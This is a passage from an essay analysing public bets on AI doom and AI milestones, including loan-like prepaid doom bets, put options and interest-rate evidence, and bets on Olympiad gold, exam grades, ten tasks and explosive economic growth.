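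In 2026 Colbourn made a second bet, this time with Caplan. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says he paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. He points out that this is a much better deal than his 2017 bet, because his money will double in under four years instead of about thirteen. He also thinks believers ought to see it the other way round, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

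The table compares the three bets. The last three columns show how likely the believer must think extinction is to break even, depending on the real interest rate at which he would otherwise trade present money for future money. The figures for the third bet are based on a full four years.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed later, plus inflation | Real interest a year | Break-even at 0% | At 5% | At 10% |
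|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 50% | 6% | none needed |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 19% | 50% | 39% | 27% |

Colbourn's bets are better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's, because few people need money badly enough to borrow at 20% above inflation. Several people besides Grilo offered to bet against Colbourn on similar terms, one of them for sums of up to six figures, while hardly anyone offered to join Colbourn's side. The terms explain the offers to bet against him, since a lender doesn't need strong views about AI to find a 20% return attractive.

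### Cheaper loans, collateral and trust

The Grilo bet set off a long public argument. One critic said that such a bet should be compared with a four-year personal loan, and that Colbourn had made a bad deal because he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later.

Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because his income was small and irregular, and that a lender had already turned him down for a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise, and a 50% fall in the price of the coins could force him to sell. If this is true, the Grilo bet was one of the few ways he had to raise the money, and the rate he accepted reflects his trouble with banks as well as his fear of AI.

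A harder problem is counterparty risk, the chance that the loser won't or can't pay. Someone who is sure the world will end in 2027 has no reason to keep €20,000 for 2028. She might even feel obliged to spend it all on preventing the disaster and face her creditor if the world survives. One participant, who did not expect doom, gave this as a reason to be wary of such bets, since a believer who took one intending to repay would seem to be acting irrationally. Colbourn answered that he put the chance of doom at more like 60%, and that destroying shared trust for short-term gain was the attitude that had got the world into this mess.

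Collateral would protect against default, but it defeats the purpose of the bet. If the believer must lock up €20,000 to guarantee repayment, she gives up the use of €20,000 to receive €10,000. Yudkowsky took this view in the discussion, and another participant said Colbourn would do better to give PauseAI the money he was proposing to lock away. Colbourn looked into pledging a house but heard that such a contract probably wouldn't hold up. An escrow agent would need to be trustworthy and would tie up the funds, and automated cryptocurrency contracts require even more collateral in case prices fall. Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake.

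A sceptic who takes a prepaid bet is making an unsecured loan to someone who expects the world to end, and his main worry is whether the borrower will repay. Grilo calculated that he would come out ahead if he received 60% of the promised repayment, and he expected to get about 90%. His estimate of extinction risk, one in ten million, barely affected the calculation. Someone who put the chance of extinction by 2028 at 30% but trusted Colbourn completely could have made the same bet.

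Colbourn said he accepted such poor terms mainly to show how serious he was: "The major motivation is signalling." He had offered to go as high as $250,000 because he thought the small Caplan–Yudkowsky bet had made little impression. Another participant objected that it is slightly bad when people publicly make bets that lose money on average, present them as statements of belief, and hope to make up the loss in publicity for their cause. Under the earlier break-even formula, a large reputational gain lowers the credence a bettor needs. But Colbourn wanted the publicity because he was frightened, and his willingness to owe about €20,000 for it is decent evidence that he was sincere, though poor evidence for any particular probability. His later bet with Caplan, at a thousandth of the stake he once offered, adds little evidence.

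A 2026 proposal is meant to remove the problem of repayment by having believers bet on events that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres or a binding US–China agreement on advanced AI. If a believer bets that the moratorium will pass and it does, she expects to live long enough to spend her winnings. If it fails, she loses money that she expects to have little time to use. Neither party has to trust the other to pay years after the result.

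Suppose someone who fears AI gives the moratorium a 15% chance of passing, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 30% chance if it doesn't. She can buy a ticket at price *c* that pays $1 if the moratorium passes. Counting only outcomes in which humanity survives, she gains (1 − *c*) with probability 0.15 × 0.9 and loses *c* with probability 0.85 × 0.3, so she breaks even at a price of about 35 cents. Someone with the same forecast for the moratorium but no fear of AI would pay at most 15 cents.

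This design solves the problem of collecting on the bet, but it is a less clear signal than the bet it replaces because observers see only the price she pays. A buyer at 30 cents might be terrified, or might just think the moratorium has a good chance. To learn anything about her fear, observers would need her honest forecast of the vote from another source. The idea drew other objections when it was published. Money might be most useful to a campaigner when a law barely passes or barely fails, and much less useful when it passes easily or has no hope, so it isn't clear which side she should take. Her stake also gives the people who bet against her a reason to block the moratorium, and it locks up money she could have spent campaigning for it.

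### Borrowing and shorting

If a prepaid bet is a loan, we could look at how believers borrow instead. Caplan ends his 2026 post by saying he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He says they obviously would if they took their view seriously.

The incentive to borrow depends on how likely a person thinks the end is. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years has, by her own estimate, a 10% chance of never repaying a ten-year loan. To her, that is worth about as much as a cut of 1.1 percentage points in the yearly interest rate. At a credence of 50%, it is worth about 7 points, and at 90%, about 26. Caplan's test therefore works well for people who are nearly sure that the end is close. Under the same test, someone like Hubinger, whose stated figure was "above 10%" in a decade, would take out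 a slightly larger mortgage, which nobody would notice.

Many believers also need money and credit for more than their own enjoyment. Those trying to prevent a disaster have to plan for the case where it is still preventable, and in that case they'll want their savings and reputations. Yudkowsky said in his early exchange with Hanson that he wouldn't be comfortable taking a loan he didn't expect to repay unless the lender understood the arrangement. Another believer, Colbourn, had been doing some of what Caplan describes, and mentioned in 2024 that he already had a loan against his cryptocurrency.

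Cowen also challenges worriers to bet against the stock market. The simple way is to short it, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that shorting would be a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and pointless if it killed everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen replies that worriers can keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out-of-the-money" put options. These give the holder the right to sell shares at a price well below today's, so they are cheap and pay off only in a crash. He argues that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the puts would pay out well before everyone dies. He suspects that worriers don't buy them because deep down they don't think it will be that bad.

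Cowen is right that a put can still pay when an outright bet on extinction can't. But it measures the chance of a crash that comes before extinction and leaves time to collect. For example, a put that costs $5,000 a year and pays $100,000 if the market collapses breaks even at a 5% yearly chance of collapse. If the ordinary chance is 4%, the seller makes $1,000 a year on average. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance over ten years is assuming about 2% a year, but she can add only the cases that include such a crash. If she expects one in a quarter of them, her total chance of collapse is 4.5%, and she loses $500 a year on average. If she expects one in three-quarters of them, she gains $500. In the first case, she might still buy the put as insurance, or she might reasonably decline.

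Timing makes this worse, because a person who fears a disaster in the next twenty years may have to pay premiums for most of that time. One fund that bets on market turbulence, a similar kind of insurance, lost 90% of its value in about five years. The 2020 pandemic crash brought its holders back only to where they had been about three and a half years earlier.

The same test is no more informative about sceptics. Someone who thinks the AI danger is a fantasy could sell puts to people who worry about it and keep the premiums. But he would also lose money in any ordinary crash, so we learn nothing about his view of AI if he declines.

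The other common reply is that believers have already bet and won. The blog Strange Loop Canon lists two usual answers to Cowen. One is that believers bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and got rich, and the other is that nobody can trade on an event so hard to foresee. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says that the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. Some recommend options that pay off if the whole stock market soars. He describes their thesis as the view that AI will become transformative and that this brings a nontrivial chance of extinction. For an investor, the first claim matters most, and the opposing view is that AI is a bubble.

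Cowen had already dismissed such purchases as "easy bets", since shares earn a normal return even for an owner who is quite wrong about AI. That seems too dismissive when someone has put most of her savings into one chipmaker, which is risky to do on a hunch. But his objection does hold if the purchase is meant as evidence that she thinks AI is dangerous, because an optimist about AI would buy Nvidia too. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

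### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates looked like a way round this problem because, in theory, they rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead by then have none. Both groups save less and borrow more, which raises real interest rates.

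Share prices are harder to interpret. The prospect of extinction lowers them, but the prospect of rapid growth could push them either way, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. An economist who accepts this would conclude that Cowen picked the wrong market.

Chow and colleagues support the theory with data. Across the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster economic growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Survey forecasts of inflation from 89 countries gave similar results. In the essay that first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Either the people worried about AI expected it too soon, or the market was wrong and anyone who shared their view could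 profit by betting that real rates would rise.

Rates have risen since, though perhaps for other reasons. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin puts the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains much of the rise. Borrowing to build data centres has probably also contributed. He thinks the rate rules out 30% growth any time soon, but says 5% growth would be hard to detect.

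A moderate fear of extinction would also be hard to detect. By the same arithmetic as for personal loans, if every investor gave extinction a 10% chance within ten years, the ten-year rate would rise by about 1.1 points. A 31% chance within thirty years would raise the thirty-year rate by 1.25 points. Nobody knows to within a point or so what the rate would be without that fear. The calm bond market is therefore strong evidence that investors don't expect the world to end soon, but weak evidence about whether they give it a serious chance.

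Another approach is to measure how yields move when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, latest version July 2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They compared these falls with yield movements around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, a movement this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days on each side, the result was no longer statistically significant.

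They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users. The site's median date for general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group. So investors seem to respond to news of faster progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted.

Andrews and Farboodi fitted a simple version of the standard theory to the releases. On that model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. Over all 30 releases, the second effect would have cut the yearly chance by 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have had to put it at 2.9% or more before ChatGPT came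 out, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi think the magnitudes are implausible enough to warrant looking at other explanations.

AI could speed up growth without raising interest rates in several ways. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his model, AI automates most human labour, growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if AI enriches shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Rates could also fall if wealthy investors save most of their gains from AI, or if faster growth makes US government debt look safer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had already objected to the original argument on the grounds that "economic growth"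 isn't really one thing. In some models where growth takes the form of new kinds of goods, for example, rates need not rise.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of models that anyone can download. Pooling the two kinds would hide part of the market's reaction.

Andrews and Farboodi also directly tested whether yields fell because investors changed their estimates of how likely money is to become useless. Extinction would make a bond worthless, and so would limitless abundance, because a person who already has everything gains nothing from another dollar. If only those estimates had changed, two bonds maturing on the same date would have gained or lost value in the same proportion. But around the releases, ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of about nine years or longer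 gained more than inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity. Changing expectations of extinction or abundance therefore can't fully explain the fall in yields, though they may be part of the explanation.

This also matters for judging individuals. Someone worried about AI who accepted the theory in 2023 could have bet on rising real interest rates, a trade expected to pay off before any catastrophe. If Maresca is right, that person could have been correct about AI and still lost money. Declining the trade is no more a sign of insincerity than declining to short the stock market.

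## Bets on AI milestones and how they have turned out

No one could collect on a bet after the end of the world, so most people who bet about AI choose an event that both sides expect to live through, such as an AI's exam result or a year of very fast economic growth. The implied probabilities in the table below are for the person betting that the event will happen and are based only on the money at stake.

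| Made | Betting on it | Betting against it | Event | Stakes (for v against) | Implied probability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 to Feb 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | AI wins Olympiad gold in mathematics by 2025 | No money; forecasts of 16% and 8% | n/a | Yudkowsky won in July 2025 |
| April 2022 | Tomás B. | Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu | At least two of seven milestones by January 2026 | $500 v $500 | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
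| April 2022 | Nathan Helm-Burger | Barnett, Besiroglu | The same by January 2030 | $1,500 v $500 | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
| January 2023 | Barnett | Bryan Caplan | AI gets an A on five of six of Caplan's midterms by January 2029 | $500 v $500 | 50% | Open, but Caplan expects to lose |
| July 2023 | Barnett | Caplan | World output grows 30% in a year by 2043 | $500 v $2,000 | 20% | Open |
| About 2024 | Holden Karnofsky | Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 v $5,000 | 17% | Open |
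| December 2024 | Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 v $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| August 2026 | William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen | Benjamin Moll, Andrew Ho | US output per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 v $240,000 | 20% | Open |

### Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected advanced AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt jump. They couldn't find a better test of this much broader disagreement, so they forecast an AI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school-age mathematicians in which about 8% of competitors win gold.

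Yudkowsky had named several things he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended. For Yudkowsky to be paid before the end, they would have had to agree on a fairly arbitrary sign that it was close. They also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but found nothing that would resolve in time.

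Christiano first thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of reach. After looking up old problems and medal cutoffs, he raised his estimate to 8% within a week. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky did less research and put the chance of gold at 16% or higher.

Unusually, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) states in advance how much the result would change Christiano's mind. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in capability, from 30% to 50%. He would also give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much. If no AI won gold, Christiano would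 gain about an eighth of a bit. He had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

A reader objected that the advice to double the weight given to anyone's views was far too strong when neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent much effort on the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, but observers wanted to know which of them had the better model of AI.

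In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems within the 4.5-hour limit for each day's session, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers. A year earlier, the company's systems had reached silver, but they needed two to three days of computing and experts to translate the problems into formal language. OpenAI had announced a gold-level score two days before Google, after testing a model in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

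Christiano conceded. Before the contest, he had set out his rules in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The system had to exist before 15 July, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. Only fully correct answers counted, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He also dealt with an old ambiguity about the deadline. Yudkowsky had once said "by end of 2025", while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the Olympiad. If a company had succeeded on the 2025 problems that December, Yudkowsky could have claimed a win that Christiano disputed.

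Stricter rules about how the AI was prepared might have reversed the result. One commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a separate bet on the same event, complained that such models would have seen the old problems, or very similar ones, in training. He gave a 30–35% chance of gold by 2026 to an AI that had not trained on contest questions. Google had given Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions, which Christiano's rules allowed.

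Yudkowsky won the bet, though he had given the gold medal only a 16% chance, against Christiano's 8%. Their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A reader who posted 30% under Christiano's original announcement also scored better than both men. Play-money traders started higher, and one pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which he thought "a steal". Most forecasters in the 2022 tournament, like Yudkowsky and Christiano, thought gold unlikely.

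Christiano's other forecast held up. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that every model that attempted the 2025 contest failed Problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Christiano got no credit for this forecast because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it. Yudkowsky, who expected fast progress, won the bet, but Christiano would have won on a slightly different question.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that AI systems were already at the level of the medal. In May 2025, Deep Think had solved a "medium-hard" problem from that year's US contest. Christiano had also seen it coming, writing before the result that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He thought he had overestimated how hard the problems were because mathematics was his own field. Yudkowsky had also picked the forecast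 of Christiano's that he disagreed with most, which made it more likely to be a mistake. So part of Christiano's loss came from misjudging contest problems, which has little to do with AI.

### Seven milestones and an early surrender

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this badly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered up to $1,000 against it. (A person's "timeline" is their estimate of when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will arrive.) They bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

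- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students
- a score above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
- Olympiad gold
- a single training run that used more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or hardware worth a billion dollars
- a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed without breaking them
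- Tesla cars that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds for 2026, and 3-to-1 odds in their own favour for the same bet with a 2030 deadline.

One reader pointed out that the offer didn't contradict the claim it was answering. Taking the 2026 bet at even odds makes sense only for someone who thinks there is at least a 50% chance that two or more milestones will be met, and the post had claimed only a 30% chance of danger. Suppose a believer is sure that at least two milestones would be met if the dangerous scenario came true. To take the bet, she must also think there is at least a 29% chance of two milestones in the remaining 70% of cases (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 ≈ 0.5). At the 2030 odds, that figure rises to 64%. A sincere believer could therefore turn down both offers. Another critic added that an AI might take over the world without ever learning to wash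 dishes.

Barnett and Besiroglu had also been less cautious than they intended. If the seven milestones were independent and equally likely, the even-odds bet on at least two of them being met would have been fair when each had about a 23% chance. But the milestones were linked, since the same improvement in language models would raise several test scores at once. This makes it more likely that none are met and also that many are, so the number of milestones is a poor guide to how hard the bet is.

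Barnett discovered his mistake within months, when a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH. Until then he had relied on what other people had written about the problems. When he downloaded them, he found that many were simple exercises. The earlier record of 6.9% had made the test look difficult, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

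Matthew Barnett later reviewed all the milestones in the bet. Continuing the trend of doubling the computing power of the largest training runs every six months would have met the training-run condition. The programming test turned out to accept wrong programs. He thought he and Besiroglu had probably been right only about the robot. He explained his error on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, saying that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

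Barnett conceded in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded in December, both before the bet's terms required it. Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had passed 80% in every MMLU subject, but he thought that winning at that point would be on a technicality. AI systems later met the benchmark and mathematics milestones, while the two that required machines to work in the physical world remained unmet for longer.

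Only two people had formally taken the offer, though dozens of forum members professed short timelines. One reader wondered if the members' real beliefs differed from the ones they talked about. Barnett's kinder explanation was that they, like him, hadn't noticed how easy the tests were. He was probably right, because almost nobody had looked at the problems. The lack of takers was therefore poor evidence about either side's sincerity.

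Barnett changed his own mind substantially, but not completely. In *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), he moved his median date for when AI would "radically transform the human condition" from about 2070 to 2047. He defined this as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. He thought the single likeliest date was about 2035, but his median was later because regulation or war might cause delays. His median for an AI that would do very well on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025.

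One reader thought this was inconsistent, arguing that the bet was supposed to test the claim of danger within three to seven years, so losing it should have led Barnett to accept that claim. But losing at two milestones had shown only that AI would pass tests sooner than Barnett thought. That was consistent with his longstanding belief that there was a huge gap between passing tests and reshaping the economy. He had expected to lose the 2030 bet from the start, and took it because at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

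### Caplan's midterms

By then Barnett was betting on the other side. In January 2023 ChatGPT took the midterm exam from Caplan's labour economics course and scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan concluded that enthusiasm about AI looked like mass hysteria. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall short of the claims made for them.

*AI Bet!* (Caplan 2023) sets out the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI Barnett chooses. If it gets an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500, and otherwise Barnett owes him $500. Barnett paid in advance. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can ask Alex Tabarrok to throw out any exam that was flawed or unfairly marked.

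Three months later, a reader ran the same exam through GPT-4. It scored 73, an A, and would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan said that a C that year and a B in three years would not have surprised him. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me" and called AI the exception to his rule. He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

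That figure is reasonable. If an AI had a 90% chance of getting an A on each exam, and the exams were independent, it would get at least five of six about 89% of the time. At 80% per exam, it would do so about 66% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so Caplan's chance of winning is presumably smaller now, though the bet can run until 2029. By July 2023 he was writing that Barnett "seems likely to beat me", which would be Caplan's first loss after 24 wins.

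Barnett had separately given GPT-4 the exam and marked it himself, awarding it 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. The model's answers differed between the two runs, so the marks aren't directly comparable, but on the minimum-wage question Caplan awarded 17 points out of 20 and Barnett awarded 8. Caplan stood to lose the bet and was still the more generous grader, which is some reason to trust both of them. The grade boundary was 60, though, and a nine-point difference on one question could change the result of a closer exam.

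The bet is easy to resolve because it uses marks on an economics exam to stand in for the question of whether AI is overrated. Caplan's readers complained about this from the start. One doubted that exam marks are a good measure of the skills people need at work. Another remarked that someone who always predicts that new technologies will fail will be right 95% of the time but miss every one that matters. The second criticism has held up better, though the first is still open, and Caplan has since bet on the economy itself.

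### Ten tasks and a choice of charity

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whose offers to bet Elon Musk went unanswered, found an opponent in Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy job at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, leaving out anything that needs a robot:

1. Follow a new film, including the plot twists and the jokes
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
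3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
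10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The tasks vary widely in difficulty, but if they were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance on each for him to break even. Because AI can miss only two, Brundage can't win unless it does at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks.

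Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even, and he and Miles Brundage warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Metaculus forecasters favored Marcus early on, with 54 of them giving him an 83% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Forecasters there also gave a 99% chance to an AI reliably answering questions about novels before 2030 and 90% to the proof task, so their doubt was mostly about the other items and the bet's earlier deadline.

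AI has not yet clearly completed many of the ten tasks. In her yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four. Marcus had forecast that no single system would manage more than four by then, and she marked him correct. That verdict is nearly a year old, and models have improved quickly since, so the count may well be higher now. The elite creative writing tasks look furthest away. *Hurtling through 2026* includes a related test, in which an AI must turn a one-paragraph request into an original text game as good as one of the best that people have made. Two AI models asked to judge agreed that the test was clearly not met.

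The outcome depends heavily on a panel of judges, whom both men must approve. The judges decide whether a task is feasible, even if no one has done it. A task counts if a system could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This helps Brundage, because no company has to write a prize-worthy novel for that task to count. Words such as "reliably" and "bug-free" help Marcus. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the proof task, the two men softened it. An AI now has to handle only 20 papers that build on theorems already in computer-checked libraries, but it must get all 20 right.

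Both men also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, with the winner choosing the charity. Brundage will therefore give away $20,000 even if he wins, which makes the headline figures misleading. If he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000. Winning gains him the equivalent of $400, because Marcus's $2,000 also goes to the charity Brundage prefers.

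The odds remain 10 to 1, so the break-even credence is still 91%, but the bet is now a weaker signal because publicity can more easily outweigh the smaller stakes. If being seen to bet is worth $1,000 to Brundage, he would accept the full stakes at a credence as low as about 86%, and the reduced stakes at about 68%. If he likes both charities equally, he would accept at any credence. Marcus and Brundage said they wanted to improve public debate, not make money. The best evidence of Brundage's confidence is that he put his name to ten specific tasks and a date.

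### Betting on growth

Caplan's later bets are about economic output rather than exam marks. In July 2023 he bet Barnett that inflation-adjusted world output would not exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan (2023) says he thinks regulators and other bottlenecks will prevent such growth. He asks how output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade, though Barnett needs much less growth than that to win.

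Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500, with both amounts growing in line with the US stock market from 2023. Caplan saw that $2,000 would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett was right. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders for $4,000 against $1,000. It also pays out if world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous peak, which would cover a boom that official output figures missed.

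Caplan dealt with the measurement problem differently in his bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy drastically, but he isn't sure whether for better or worse. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan owes him $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Karnofsky owes Caplan $1,000.

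Output must grow by an average of about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, roughly the rate the world has been used to, it would grow about 1.8-fold. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost over every previous 20-year period.

Karnofsky has also agreed that Caplan will judge the bet, and that Caplan need only find it "plausible" that either condition was met. Caplan will count output that official statistics miss, such as goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky is generous to trust his opponent with this. An official statistic would be harder to skew, but it might leave out the kind of strange economy that Karnofsky is worried about.

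The famine half of the bet has two gaps. Karnofsky meant the bet to capture the idea that AI will make things "extremely crazy", but he would also win if a nuclear war or pandemic unrelated to AI halved world output. And if either man dies before the bet is settled, no money changes hands, though a backup judge will still declare a winner. A disaster bad enough to halve the world economy could easily kill one of them, so the dollars at stake on that side are worth less than they look.

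The largest of these bets took two days to negotiate on X in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on the 14th, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms the same day. Under the terms recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, measured up to a year earlier.

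Moll added the peak rule on the 15th to exclude recoveries. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 in a slump and rebounded to 95 the next year, the growth of almost 19% would not count because output per person would still be below its old peak. MacAskill added that "per person" means per human. Otherwise, if statisticians counted AI systems as people, the growing population could hide a boom. The parties will use the official statistics agency's figures to settle the bet, and a neutral arbiter, whom they have yet to choose, will settle disputes.

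The totals of $240,000 against $60,000 combine three bets. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Andrew Ho has made two bets of $100,000 against $25,000, one with Samuel Albanie and one with Tom Cohen, so he has put up five-sixths of the money on the sceptical side. None of the money is in escrow, and the parties are relying on each other's reputations. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok says he doesn't think either side is bluffing and that he would side with Moll.

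The growth side probably has to believe its chance of winning is higher than the implied 20%. Its winnings rise with consumer prices but not with the stock market, so it would receive an ordinary sum in a much richer country. If a dollar is worth half as much to the winners there, the credence they need rises to about 33%, as with the earlier $100 bet at the same odds. MacAskill has partly avoided this problem by directing his winnings to charities working on AI safety and related risks, which he may think need the money more in a boom.

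The same economic growth can win one of these bets and lose another. Suppose output grew by 10% a year for 15 years in both the US and the world. That would be extraordinary, and Karnofsky would win because world output would have quadrupled. But Barnett would lose to Caplan, and the MacAskill side would lose to Moll and Ho, because growth would not have reached their thresholds in any single year. The sceptics would also win on paper if a catastrophe came without a boom first, since every bet except Karnofsky's is about the speed of growth and not about danger. Barnett expects fast growth to come late. In a 2025 forecast that Taylor collected, he did not expect US growth to pass 15% in any year up to 2029.

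### Thresholds and judges

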